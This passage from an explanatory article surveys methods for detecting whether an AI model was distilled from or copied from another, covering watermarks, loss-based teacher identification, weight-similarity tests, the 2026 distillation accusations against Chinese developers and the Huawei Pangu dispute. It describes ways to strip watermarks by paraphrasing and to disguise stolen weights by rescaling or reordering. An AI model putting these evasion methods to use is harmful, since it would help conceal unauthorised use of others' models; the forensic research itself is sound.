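Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, barely changed the weights, so it is unsurprising that it did not remove the watermark. The other results are more worrying for owners because the competitor could evade detection without making its student worse at mathematics. Students trained on rewritten solutions solved more than 77% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 68% to 69% for students trained on the originals. Further fine-tuning also raised the average score on those problems. Each rewriting result comes from at most 20 students, but the drop in detection is too large to be explained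 by the small sample.

A competitor can also rewrite the training data specifically to remove the watermark. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) describes an attack that first estimates which words the watermark favours in each context. The paraphrasing model then lowers the scores of those words as it rewrites the data.

Owners who can inspect a student's weights have more options. A test using the weights flagged at least 92% of students at a threshold of 0.05, even after the further fine-tuning. But it used the exact answers on which the students had trained, which an owner rarely has. Chang and colleagues note that this result shows the students still remember those answers, which is weaker than showing that the watermark survives. When a competitor had moderately rewritten the training data, the same kind of test detected most cases only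 if it had the rewritten version.

### Watermarks designed for students to learn

An ordinary green list boosts every green token equally, including words that a student would hardly ever write. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, instead concentrate the boost where it should affect a student most. The owner doesn't know which model the competitor will train, so a stand-in called the proxy supplies a probability q_t for each token t. The adjustment to the token's score is proportional to

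q_t × (1 − L) if t is green, and −q_t × L if t is red

where L is the proxy's total probability for all green tokens. Suppose the proxy gives "grey" 40%, "damp" 19% and "leaden" 1%, all green, and "overcast" 40%, which is red. L is then 0.60. The adjustments are +0.16 for "grey", +0.076 for "damp", +0.004 for "leaden" and −0.24 for "overcast". An ordinary green list would raise "leaden" as much as "grey", which harms the text and teaches the student little.

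To test a suspect model, the owner measures the average probability g of a green token over n distinct contexts. If the weights are unavailable, the owner samples one token per context and uses the share of green tokens as g. A cautious upper limit on the p-value is exp(−2n(g − γ)²). With 10,000 contexts, γ = 0.5 and g = 0.52, the limit is about 0.0003.

On school mathematics, the targeted version gave a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the ordinary green list, and the teacher was equally accurate with both. This is an improvement, but 0.01 is modest evidence for an owner who screens many suspects. Both versions change the teacher's probabilities, so strengthening the mark worsens the answers customers get.

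Another approach trains the mark into the teacher's weights. *How To Catch a Distilled Model*, an online article by independent researchers, describes a teacher fine-tuned so that certain internal units, when active, slightly raise or lower the probabilities of 256 randomly chosen tokens. The researchers compared the student's probabilities with the real pattern and with 1,000 random ones. The mark was clear in a student trained on the teacher's full probabilities. For a student trained on text alone, two versions of the test gave p-values of 0.01 and 0.04, and neither met the researchers' threshold. Commercial APIs return at most a few probabilities per token, so the text-only result is the relevant one for most disputes.

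Some developers use a teacher model only to grade the student's answers, so the student never sees an answer from the teacher. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) found that a watermark can still pass to the student through the scores. The mark appears in the form of the student's answers and in how the student solves problems. Continued training weakened the mark but left it detectable, and a targeted attempt to remove it weakened it further.

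### What this means for Claude

Anthropic began watermarking new Claude models in August 2026, citing the EU AI Act. It doesn't present the watermark as a defence against distillation. The method is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, one of the four watermarks in Chang and colleagues' experiments. In those experiments, the basin test detected 96% of students at a three-token window and a threshold of 0.01.

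That figure may not carry over, because Anthropic hasn't disclosed the window size of Claude's watermark. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) used a reference version of SynthID-Text with a four-token window, longer than any that Chang and colleagues tried. Student models trained on Claude's answers before the watermark was in place can't have inherited it.

Outsiders have trouble confirming even that Claude's text carries the watermark. In August Anthropic promised a detection service "soon", but most people still couldn't test for the watermark in late November, according to *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026). Desyatirikov tried to detect it without the key by asking Claude to write some digits and then name one of four fruits. If a watermark is present, the digits should affect the choice of fruit. Ten versions of a published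 test detected no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked.

In a redesigned test, Fable's preference for one fruit varied by 57 percentage points with the last digit, compared with 7 and 12 points for two older Claude models listed at the time as unwatermarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance. An unwatermarked Qwen model also varied by 59 points. Anthropic later added the watermark to the two older models, and one of them then showed the same pattern as Fable without refusing any requests. The watermark is therefore the most likely explanation, though only someone with the key could confirm or rule this out.

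### Stolen weights need a different mark

A watermark applied during generation protects against a competitor who has only the model's answers, but not against a thief who has copied its weights. The software that picks the tokens adds the watermark, and the weights contain no trace of it. If the thief runs the weights with ordinary software, the answers are unmarked and the owner can't use the key to identify them.

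A text watermark can expose a service that secretly forwards its customers' prompts to the model owner's API. The owner's software has already marked the API's answers, and they stay marked unless the service rewrites them heavily, so the owner can apply the ordinary z-test to the text and doesn't need the more delicate tests for student models.

A text watermark survives theft of the model only if it is in the model's weights. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) showed that a model trained to imitate a watermarked teacher can learn to produce watermarked text without special software. Fine-tuning the model on normal text weakened this ability, and watermarks that distort the text less took many more examples to learn. The technique also allows forgery, since an attacker could train a model to produce harmful text with another company's watermark.

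In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues addressed the fading by confining the watermark to one kind of text, which was French in their main experiments. On French text, they trained the model to match its own original probabilities with green-list tokens boosted. On all other text, they penalised it for making any token more likely than before. To test a suspect model, the owner asks it 1,000 questions in French, joins the answers and calculates a z-score.

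On three models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights, adding the mark lowered average benchmark scores by at most one point. The test detected the mark under all 25 ordinary deployment conditions tested, including fine-tuning, quantization and changed system prompts, and against five deliberate attacks. But *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* describes another attack, in which the thief learns the favoured word pairs from the model's marked answers and suppresses them.

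A trained-in mark of this kind could in principle also pass to a student, because the model's French answers carry a green-list pattern. A competitor who collected only English answers would get almost none of that pattern.

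## Signs that a model was trained on another model's answers

If a teacher model's answers carry no watermark, its owner has to look for other traces of them in a suspected student. This is harder than recognising a derivative, because the student may have none of the teacher's weights and two models can resemble each other for many reasons. Suppose a suspect model S writes much like a model T:

| Possible reason | How an examiner could check it |
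|---|---|
| S's developer trained it on T's answers | Use the tests described below |
| Both developers used similar web pages, some of which may contain T's answers | See whether other models trained on similar data resemble T as closely |
| S and T derive from the same base model | Measure how S has changed since that base model |
| Both learned from a third model | Include the third model among the possible teachers |
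| T learned from S | Compare the dates on which the two models appeared |
| S's developer secretly forwards prompts to T | Test S's weights directly, if they are available |

A third model is especially hard to rule out, because many developers have trained on other models' answers. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) needed student models whose teachers they could be sure of, so for *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* they trained some themselves as well as using published models.

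### Names and habits of style

Suspicion often starts when a chatbot identifies itself as a competitor's model. It may have learned the name from training on that model's answers, but it may also have learned it from chatbot conversations posted online, and a system prompt can make any model use any name. A developer can also delete the competitor's name from the training data, so a chatbot that never gives that name may still have been trained on the competitor's answers.

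*Leave It to the Experts* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) pressed models harder about their identity, using adversarial prompts designed to make them contradict themselves. It tested nine pairs of small models, each made up of one student of DeepSeek-R1 and one model trained without it. The prompts didn't identify the student in any pair. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so the prompts probably drew no useful contradiction from either model. The students had trained only on subjects such as mathematics, chemistry and riddles, which gave them little opportunity to learn a model's name.

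Habits of style are somewhat better evidence. Rawat and colleagues looked at 200 mathematics answers from each of several models. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct used numbered "Step" headings in every answer, about seven on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in 33% of its answers, and QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote "I've got this problem" in 17.5%. The strength of this evidence also depends on how often unrelated models write the same things, which Rawat and colleagues didn't report. A competitor can suppress such habits by asking the teacher model to answer in an unusual format.

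### Measuring the change since an earlier model

Rawat and colleagues' main test doesn't measure how closely S resembles T. It measures whether S has moved towards T since an earlier model of the same family, R. Whatever both R and S learned from the web, or inherited from a common ancestor, should largely cancel out. For a question x and a candidate teacher's answer y, the score is

score = ℓ_R(x, y) − ℓ_S(x, y)

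where ℓ is a model's average loss, the negative log-probability it assigns to each token of the answer. A lower loss means that the model finds the text more predictable.

Suppose candidate A's answers have an average loss of 0.80 under R and 0.50 under S, while candidate B's have 0.45 under R and 0.40 under S. Subtracting the loss under S from the loss under R gives scores of 0.30 for A and 0.05 for B, so A is the more likely teacher. B's answers have a lower loss than A's under S, but they also do under R.

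To test this, the researchers fine-tuned four small base models on about 1,000 answers from one of three teachers, and kept the 19 students whose mathematics results improved. The score identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students. S's loss without the comparison to R identified the right one for only two. The test questions came from a different collection from the training questions, and the method worked almost as well with programming questions. In a separate experiment with one small base model, training on 32 answers was enough to reveal the teacher.

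The score was less reliable when the teacher had been instructed to answer in a special format unknown to the examiner. It then identified the teacher for only two of four students. Showing each candidate teacher a few of the student's answers first, so that it would write in a similar style, raised this to three.

The researchers then tested the score on seven published models whose developers had disclosed that they learned from DeepSeek-R1. It picked R1 from ten candidates every time. But when the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the score never picked R1.

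That is a serious limitation, because companies such as OpenAI don't show customers their models' full reasoning. The owner of a closed model could supply the hidden reasoning for a test, but this may not help much, since a competitor who saw only the final answers couldn't have trained on that reasoning.

### Did the suspect have a teacher at all?

One candidate always scores highest, even if S never learned from any of them. Rawat and colleagues therefore look at the margin between the two highest-scoring candidates, and report distillation only if it exceeds a threshold. They tested each student once with its true teacher on the list and once without, so guessing would be right half the time. These are the shares of correct verdicts from the margin alone:

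| Students tested | Models used to set the threshold | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own | The same students | 85.5% |
| The researchers' own | Other students, including some with the same teacher | 82.9% |
| The researchers' own | Only students of other teachers | 60.5% |
| Published students of R1 | The researchers' own students | 53.6% |
| Published students of R1 | Other published students of R1 | 92.9% |

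The threshold has to suit the teacher. The teacher's owner could set it by training a few student models on the teacher's answers before testing the suspect, which takes little compute if the students are small. However, a threshold based on small students may not suit a very large suspect.

The researchers' final, stricter procedure requires the margin to be significantly above the threshold on two separate sets of questions, and both sets have to point to the same teacher. It detected all 12 students of the two teachers that write out their reasoning, but only one of the seven students of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which doesn't. With the true teacher removed from the list, the procedure never identified a wrong teacher when the threshold came partly from students of the same teacher, but it did so in five of 19 cases when the threshold came only from students of other teachers.

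All of these students were trained on a teacher's answers, even when the teacher wasn't on the list, so the experiments don't measure how often the procedure would flag a developer who hadn't used another model's answers.

The paper describes the method as needing only black-box access, but the examiner must obtain the suspect's probability for every token of the teacher's answers, which is easy if the suspect's weights are open but usually impossible if it is a commercial service. The examiner also needs a suitable earlier model, R. The share of GPT-OSS-120B's students that the method matched to their teacher fell from 100% to zero when R was a base model but the suspect was instruction-tuned.

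### Three open cases

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to three well-known models whose developers haven't disclosed such a teacher. They call the results preliminary.

The clearest case is Alibaba's QwQ-32B, released in March 2025. The researchers compared it with QwQ-32B-Preview, released in November 2024, and found that it had moved most towards DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 was released in January 2025, between the two, which fits the idea that Alibaba trained on its answers. The preview is also a close relative of QwQ-32B, which makes it a good baseline. Alibaba and DeepSeek could still have both drawn on the same third source during those months.

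The evidence about DeepSeek-R1 itself is weaker. OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top of the candidates, but R was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller and older model, so the comparison also picked up everything else that DeepSeek had changed in between. One of the paper's authors works at OpenAI, which had already accused DeepSeek of obtaining its models' hidden reasoning, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

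The third case, GPT-OSS, shows how the method can identify the wrong teacher. OpenAI made both GPT-OSS and o1, so o1 is a plausible teacher, but the method ranked it low and put DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview at the top. Rawat and colleagues think o1 scored badly because its full reasoning isn't public. If R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview learned from o1, they might rank highest merely because they resemble o1 and their reasoning is visible.

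For o1 there is a supplementary test. It uses unusual symbols more often than most models, so the researchers made a second copy of its answers with each such symbol written as a code. For example, a bullet point became "\u2022". They then measured how much better the suspect's score was on the original than on the coded copy:

| Models | Difference |
|---|---|
| Four small students of o1 | 0.057 to 0.073 |
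| Nine models not expected to have learned from o1 | −0.073 to 0.037 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, compared with GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, compared with GPT-2 XL | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1, compared with DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 0.94 |

The two GPT-OSS results show that changing the earlier model can shift the difference by 0.5, about seven times the largest value for any known student, so R1's figure is less conclusive than it looks. An old R may simply handle symbols badly. The researchers regard this test as a cue that needs support from other evidence.

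### Training comparison models

To calculate a false-positive rate, an examiner needs to know how a model that didn't learn from the teacher would behave. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, a short preliminary study, estimate this by training such models themselves. Their procedure, which they call distillation inference, has four steps:

1. The examiner collects questions that the suspect's developer sent to the teacher, along with the teacher's reasoning on each. The experiment used 500 questions.
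2. The examiner trains 50 comparison models to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and another 50 on reference answers that don't come from the teacher. Each model sees a random half of the questions.
3. For every question, the examiner measures how well each comparison model predicts the teacher's reasoning. This gives two ranges of scores, one for distilled models and one for independent ones.
4. The examiner calculates how much better the suspect's score g_i fits the distilled range than the independent range, and adds up the results:

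Λ = Σ log [P(g_i | distilled) / P(g_i | independent)]

Suppose that on one question the distilled models give the teacher's tokens an average log-probability of −0.50 and the independent models −0.60, both with a standard deviation of 0.10. A suspect with −0.52 adds 0.3 to the total:

(0.08² − 0.02²) / (2 × 0.10²) = 0.3

That multiplies the odds of distillation by only 1.35. But if all 500 questions pointed the same way, Λ would be 150.

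The suspect's scores on different questions aren't independent, so Λ doesn't give real odds. Chen and Du instead rank the suspect against the 50 independent comparison models and calculate a p-value with the formula from the training-order test, using these models in place of the reshuffled orders.

The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the suspect models were versions of Llama-3.2-3B. Individual questions barely separated distilled models from independent ones, with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.67. Combining all 500 questions separated them perfectly, with a true-positive rate of 1.0 at a significance level of 0.02.

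With 50 independent models, the lowest p-value the test can produce is 1/51, so the p-value of 0.02 reflects the number of models trained, not the strength of the evidence. The examiner would have to train 999 independent models to reach 0.001.

The independent models also learned only from reference answers, and the study doesn't test any that learned from a different teacher's reasoning. Such models might score higher just because they have learned to write out reasoning in a similar way.

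Chen and Du tested suspect models trained on paraphrases of the teacher's reasoning. The paraphrases lowered Λ, especially when another model had written them, but the test still flagged every suspect model at the 0.05 level.

In practice, the hardest requirement may be obtaining the questions that the suspect was trained on. To have them, the owner must already have identified the developer's accounts and kept records of their requests. The test also assumes that the developer and the examiner used the same training procedure, but the examiner would rarely know which procedure the developer used.

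Chen and Du's version for services that return only text compares the suspect's preferred next token with the teacher's at every point in the reasoning. To use it, the examiner would need the service to continue a partly written answer, and might need a separate query for each token.

### Mixture-of-experts signatures

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router chooses a few smaller networks, called experts, to process each token. DeepSeek-R1, for example, chooses eight out of 256. Li and colleagues suggest that a student inherits some of its teacher's internal habits along with its answers, and that these habits show up in the choice of experts.

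An examiner who has only a model's text can't see which experts it uses. Li and colleagues therefore train a mixture-of-experts model as a proxy. They fine-tune one copy to imitate the teacher, using its answers to 280 prompts, and another to imitate the suspect, using its answers to the same prompts. They then compare how often each expert is active in each subject, and how often each pair of experts is active together, in the two copies.

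The experts are numbered arbitrarily, so the comparison uses the renumbering that makes the two proxies most alike. If one proxy's three experts handle 50%, 30% and 20% of the mathematics tokens and the other's handle 20%, 50% and 30%, renumbering makes the shares identical. The same renumbering also has to work for every other subject.

The nine pairs of models from the identity test supplied the data. In each pair, the method had to pick out the student of DeepSeek-R1:

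| Method | Pairs correct (of 9) | Reported average |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about identity | 0 | 0% |
| A classifier trained on writing style | 7 | 88% |
| A proxy for the teacher only | 8 | 94% |
| Proxies for both models | 9 | 100% |

The reported averages weight code, mathematics, science and puzzles equally, although mathematics and puzzles had only one pair each. The best method beat the style classifier by two pairs, both in code.

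Oddly, the method did better with a proxy for the student than when Li and colleagues looked at the student's own experts. They suggest that using the same kind of proxy on both sides makes the comparison more precise. But a proxy learns only from text, so it can't reveal anything about a model's internal workings that isn't already in the text. The perfect score may come from differences in style that the proxies happen to bring out.

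The task was also easier than a real investigation, where an examiner normally has one suspect and no otherwise identical model that never learned from the teacher to compare it with. The method ranks two candidates but doesn't provide a threshold or p-value for judging one alone.

### What each test needs

| Test | Access to the suspect | Other requirements | Largest student of known origin |
|---|---|---|---|
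| Change since an earlier model | Token probabilities | An earlier relative and answers from the possible teachers | 70 billion weights |
| Trained comparison models | Token probabilities, or the preferred next token throughout the teacher's text | Questions the suspect trained on, and about 100 trained models | 3 billion weights |
| Mixture-of-experts proxies | Text | A trained proxy for each model, and a second candidate for comparison | 7 billion weights |

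Rawat and colleagues examined DeepSeek-R1, which has about 685 billion weights, but the correct answer for that model isn't known, so the result can't confirm that their test works at that size. All three studies also concentrate on students that learned to imitate a single teacher's text. A developer could instead combine several teachers, or use a teacher only to grade the student's work.

### The accusations of 2026

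Developers have made much larger claims about distillation than these tests could yet support, mostly using a different kind of evidence. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused three Chinese developers of collecting answers from Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence linking the accounts to the developer |
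|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Request metadata, infrastructure and timing that matched its product plans |

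Anthropic also cites IP addresses and says that other companies had seen some of the same activity. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

MiniMax accounts for almost four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 1%, but exchanges differ in value. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and that reasoning would be especially useful for training a reasoning model.

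*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. By September, Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. That is about nine times the February total for all three developers. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each. No person types that many prompts, but a legitimate customer's software could send them, so volume alone isn't proof of distillation.

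Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, includes a chapter on illicit distillation. By then, Anthropic had attributed such campaigns to seven Chinese developers, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

Two days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had published a joint advisory. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), it accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. CyberScoop adds that the agencies consider distillation a critical part of China's AI industrial policy.

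The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory also lists the American models each company targeted and explains how the company disguised its requests. The article describes the campaigns as running "since late 2024", but a listed model that was first available in 2026 can't have been used to train a student model released in 2025, even if the same company was collecting answers from other models at the time.

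In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the amount of data that distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. This figure doesn't measure how much earlier data had already gone into other companies' models, and it presumably leaves out any campaign that Anthropic failed to notice.

### The replies

In April, the Chinese embassy rejected similar claims in a White House memo as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The memo had accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. The embassy replied five months before the advisory was published, so it wasn't responding to the advisory's more specific allegations about six named companies.

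### From collecting answers to training on them

An accuser who claims that a company improved its model by distillation has to show that the company controlled the accounts, used them to collect answers, and trained a model on those answers, and that the training helped. Account records can be strong evidence for the first two points. Anthropic's February post doesn't report any test of the resulting models, so the evidence for training is indirect. The prompts looked like requests for training data, and the timing of the traffic fitted a new release.

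Records of exchanges can include other uses, such as the alleged forwarding of customers' prompts to Claude that the Free Press Journal reported. Those exchanges would count as unauthorised access even if nobody trained on them. The three tests above might miss the effects of DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude to grade answers.

The effect on the final model is even harder to establish. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". The number of exchanges isn't enough to establish this, because we would also need to know how good the models would have been without them. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation has contributed to China's AI sector. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since it competes with these developers and cites distillation as a reason for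 restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

Outsiders can't check the account records unless Anthropic shares them. A behavioural test would be easier to repeat. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have released open-weight models, so anyone with enough computing power can obtain those models' token probabilities.

Anthropic could also combine its records with a behavioural test. For each recorded question, it could have the same version of Claude write a new answer under the same settings, then check whether the suspect model assigns a higher probability to the recorded answer or the new one. If the suspect never trained on the recorded answers, they should score higher about half the time. If they scored higher on 540 of 1,000 unrelated questions, the p-value would be about 0.006. General resemblance to Claude couldn't explain the difference, because Claude wrote both answers. A shared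 ancestor or a third teacher couldn't explain it either, unless that model had also learned from the recorded answers.

The training-order test, which relies on similar reasoning, suggests that the signal could be faint. A large model may see each answer only once among many millions, so the examiner might need far more than 1,000 questions. A negative result wouldn't rule out that the suspect model's developer used the answers, since it might have rewritten them or used them only for grading. Even a positive result wouldn't show whether the developer collected the answers itself or got them from someone else.

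## From resemblance to proof of unauthorised use

To accuse a developer of using a model without permission, an owner has to establish four things:

1. The suspect model resembles the source model.
2. Independent development would not have produced that resemblance.
3. The source model came first.
4. The suspect's developer had no permission to use the source model in this way.

A very strong case on one point can't make up for a weak one on another. Suppose an owner is 95% sure that the suspect descends from the source but only 40% sure that its developer lacked permission. If the two judgements are independent, the accusation has a 38% chance of being right.

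Resemblance is usually the easiest part to establish, provided that other people can check it. A service can change its model at any time, so an examiner needs dated records of the questions, settings and answers. If the suspect model is open-weight, anyone can repeat the comparison on the same files.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 4 July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its new open model, Pangu Pro MoE, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. zhangxinyue (2025) reported on the news site TMTPost that the unnamed accuser claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The accuser's identity matters little here, because both companies had published their models' weights.

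Huawei was accused of making Pangu, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights, by "upcycling" Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model without separate experts. Upcycling means copying a smaller model's weights into a larger design and training the result further.

The group's paper, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, relies on a very simple measurement. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer has four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) that control how tokens draw on one another. For each matrix, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of its weights, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. This gave four curves per model, showing how the spread changes from the first layer to the last. They then calculated the correlation between each of Pangu's curves and the matching Qwen curve:

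| Attention matrix | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Query | 0.867 |
| Key | 0.928 |
| Value | 0.939 |
| Output | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

Huawei denied the accusation the next day. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* reports its statement that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, Huawei also claimed that it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips and had properly licensed and marked all open-source components. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

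Neither the chips nor the code licences show whether the weights were copied. A developer can continue training someone else's weights on any suitable chips, and can credit open-source code properly without disclosing where the weights came from. Only the claim of training from scratch directly contradicts the accusation.

### How high is 0.927?

A correlation of 0.927 does not by itself prove copying, because two curves can correlate strongly just because both rise. Suppose the spread of one model's query weights across five layers is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the spread in an unrelated model is 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. The correlation is 0.98. If most models' weights spread out more in deeper layers, nearly every pair of models will score this high.

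The accuser therefore needs the distribution of scores from pairs of unrelated models. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) recall in *modelDNA* that people argued for days about a score of 0.927 until they saw it beside that distribution.

Yoon and colleagues compared 12 models and found that most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Within Alibaba's Qwen family, the range was 0.4 to 0.9. The choice between these two backgrounds makes a large difference. If each range covers about 95% of its pairs and the scores are roughly normal, the calculation is:

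| Background | Mean | Standard deviation | Pangu's distance above the mean | Pairs that would score as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most pairs (0.3 to 0.7) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 4.3 standard deviations | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Qwen family (0.4 to 0.9) | 0.65 | 0.125 | 2.2 standard deviations | About 1 in 75 |

The normal curve is a crude approximation here, and 12 models are far too few to establish a rate of 1 in 100,000. They form 66 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent because each model appears in 11 of them. The Qwen figures may also be too strict a standard for Huawei, which had no obvious reason to share Alibaba's private training methods. An examiner would want many more models from other companies, especially ones with the same number of layers and a similar design.

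The paper has stronger evidence on cases where one model does descend from another. Its curves barely changed when Nvidia fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B, and they stayed similar when Alibaba upcycled its own Qwen-1.8B into a mixture-of-experts model. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also had similar curves in their feed-forward networks, the other main part of each layer, whereas Qwen2.5-14B and another Qwen mixture-of-experts model did not. So the curves often stay similar after upcycling, but the paper doesn't establish how often independent models match by chance.

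### Inspecting the weights more closely

The spread of a matrix reduces millions of weights to one number. Other methods use much more of the information in the files, which is why they scored much better than black-box tests on LeaFBench.

HuRef treats each model's weights as one long vector and uses cosine similarity to measure how closely two models' vectors point in the same direction. For example, if fine-tuning changes weights of (3, 4) to (3.1, 3.9), the new weights have a similarity of 0.9996 with the originals, while (4, −3) has a similarity of 0. With billions of weights, unrelated vectors are almost always close to perpendicular, so their similarity is near 0. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports HuRef scores near zero for models of independent origin and 0.999 for Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version.

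A thief can disguise the direction of a stolen model's weights without changing how the model behaves. If a query weight is 0.6 and the corresponding key weight is 0.5, doubling one and halving the other leaves their product at 0.30, and the model uses only the product. Reordering the weights in a consistent way has a similar effect. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that HuRef's direction score for Llama-2-7B fell to 0.60 after rescaling and to 0.39 after reordering.

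Wang and colleagues' own method, GhostSpec, instead multiplies each layer's query matrix by its key matrix and its value matrix by its output matrix, then compares the products' singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Rescaling and reordering leave these values unchanged, and the similarity score for both disguised copies stayed at 0.98. An alignment step matches up the layers when one model has more than the other.

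Wang and colleagues applied GhostSpec to Pangu and seven other models:

| Model compared with Pangu | Relation to Qwen2.5-14B | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath-Nemotron-14B | Fine-tuned from it | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | – | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Coding version | 0.77 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | Different developer | 0.35 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | Earlier generation | 0.06 |
| Llama-2-13B | Different developer | 0.00 |
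| StableLM-2-12B | Different developer | 0.00 |

The pattern is consistent with Pangu being derived from Qwen2.5-14B or a close relative. A Qwen-like design wouldn't explain it, since Pangu hardly resembles Qwen1.5-14B. But these scores should also be compared with scores between models from different developers. In the same comparison, Meta's Llama-2-13B and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-14B scored 0.78 with each other. Wang and colleagues describe the Pangu result as a potential connection and call for further evidence.

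### A test of matching positions

Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, reached a much firmer conclusion with a method called MDIR. It starts with the table that converts each token into a list of numbers before the first layer, which for Qwen2.5-14B is a list of 5,120 numbers. What each position represents depends on the random weights from which training began, so position 7 in one model has no reason to correspond to position 7, or to any other single position, in an independent model.

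Each position in a copy's vectors corresponds to a position in the original's, even if a thief has shuffled them. Suppose model A represents "cat" as (3, 1) and "dog" as (1, 2), while model B represents them as (1, 3) and (2, 1). Swapping the two positions in B's vectors makes them identical to A's.

MDIR takes the tokens that both models have in common and finds the rotation that best turns one model's lists into the other's. It then looks for the reordering of positions that comes closest to this rotation, and adds up the entries of the rotation matrix at the matching positions. For lists of n numbers, a perfect match gives a total, c, of n. If the models are independent, every rotation should be equally likely, and the p-value is at most roughly

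n! × exp(−c²/2)

The factor n! is the number of possible orderings, and it corrects for the method picking the best one. With n = 5,120, this limit falls below 1 only when c exceeds about 278. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had 101,486 tokens in common, and c was 3,862. This puts the p-value below 10^−3,000,000. Zhang found similarly strong matches inside the layers and concluded that Pangu reuses Qwen's weights.

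The chance of 1 in 10^3,000,000 shouldn't be taken literally, because Zhang warns that rounding errors make the reported p-values too small. But even halving c to 1,931 would leave a p-value of around 10^−790,000, so rounding errors can't make coincidence a plausible explanation for the match. A mislabelled file or a mistake in the code is far more likely than coincidence, and a second team should check for both.

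Zhang also tested whether similar training data could cause a match, by training four small models from two sets of random initial weights on two datasets. MDIR matched the models that shared initial weights, even when their data differed, and didn't match models that shared only their data. It also found no relationship between the independently developed DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. By contrast, REEF, which compares internal states, gave similarities above 0.8 for some early layers of two unrelated models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

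A match could therefore also come from a shared random start. Two teams could in principle have the same random start if they used the same software with the same settings, but this seems far-fetched for two companies training models of different designs.

Zhang's result is much harder to reconcile with independent development than the original correlation of 0.927. Huawei's July statement came before both later analyses, so it doesn't address them. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party was able to rerun the calculations during the dispute. Independently repeating MDIR on the published files would now be more useful than another correlation.

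### What weight inspection can and can't confirm

Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA to make such checks routine. It combines four kinds of weight comparison, including the spread curves, HuRef's direction score and singular values. To save time, it reads only a sample of each model, typically 100 to 300 megabytes of the 15 gigabytes in a model with 7 billion weights.

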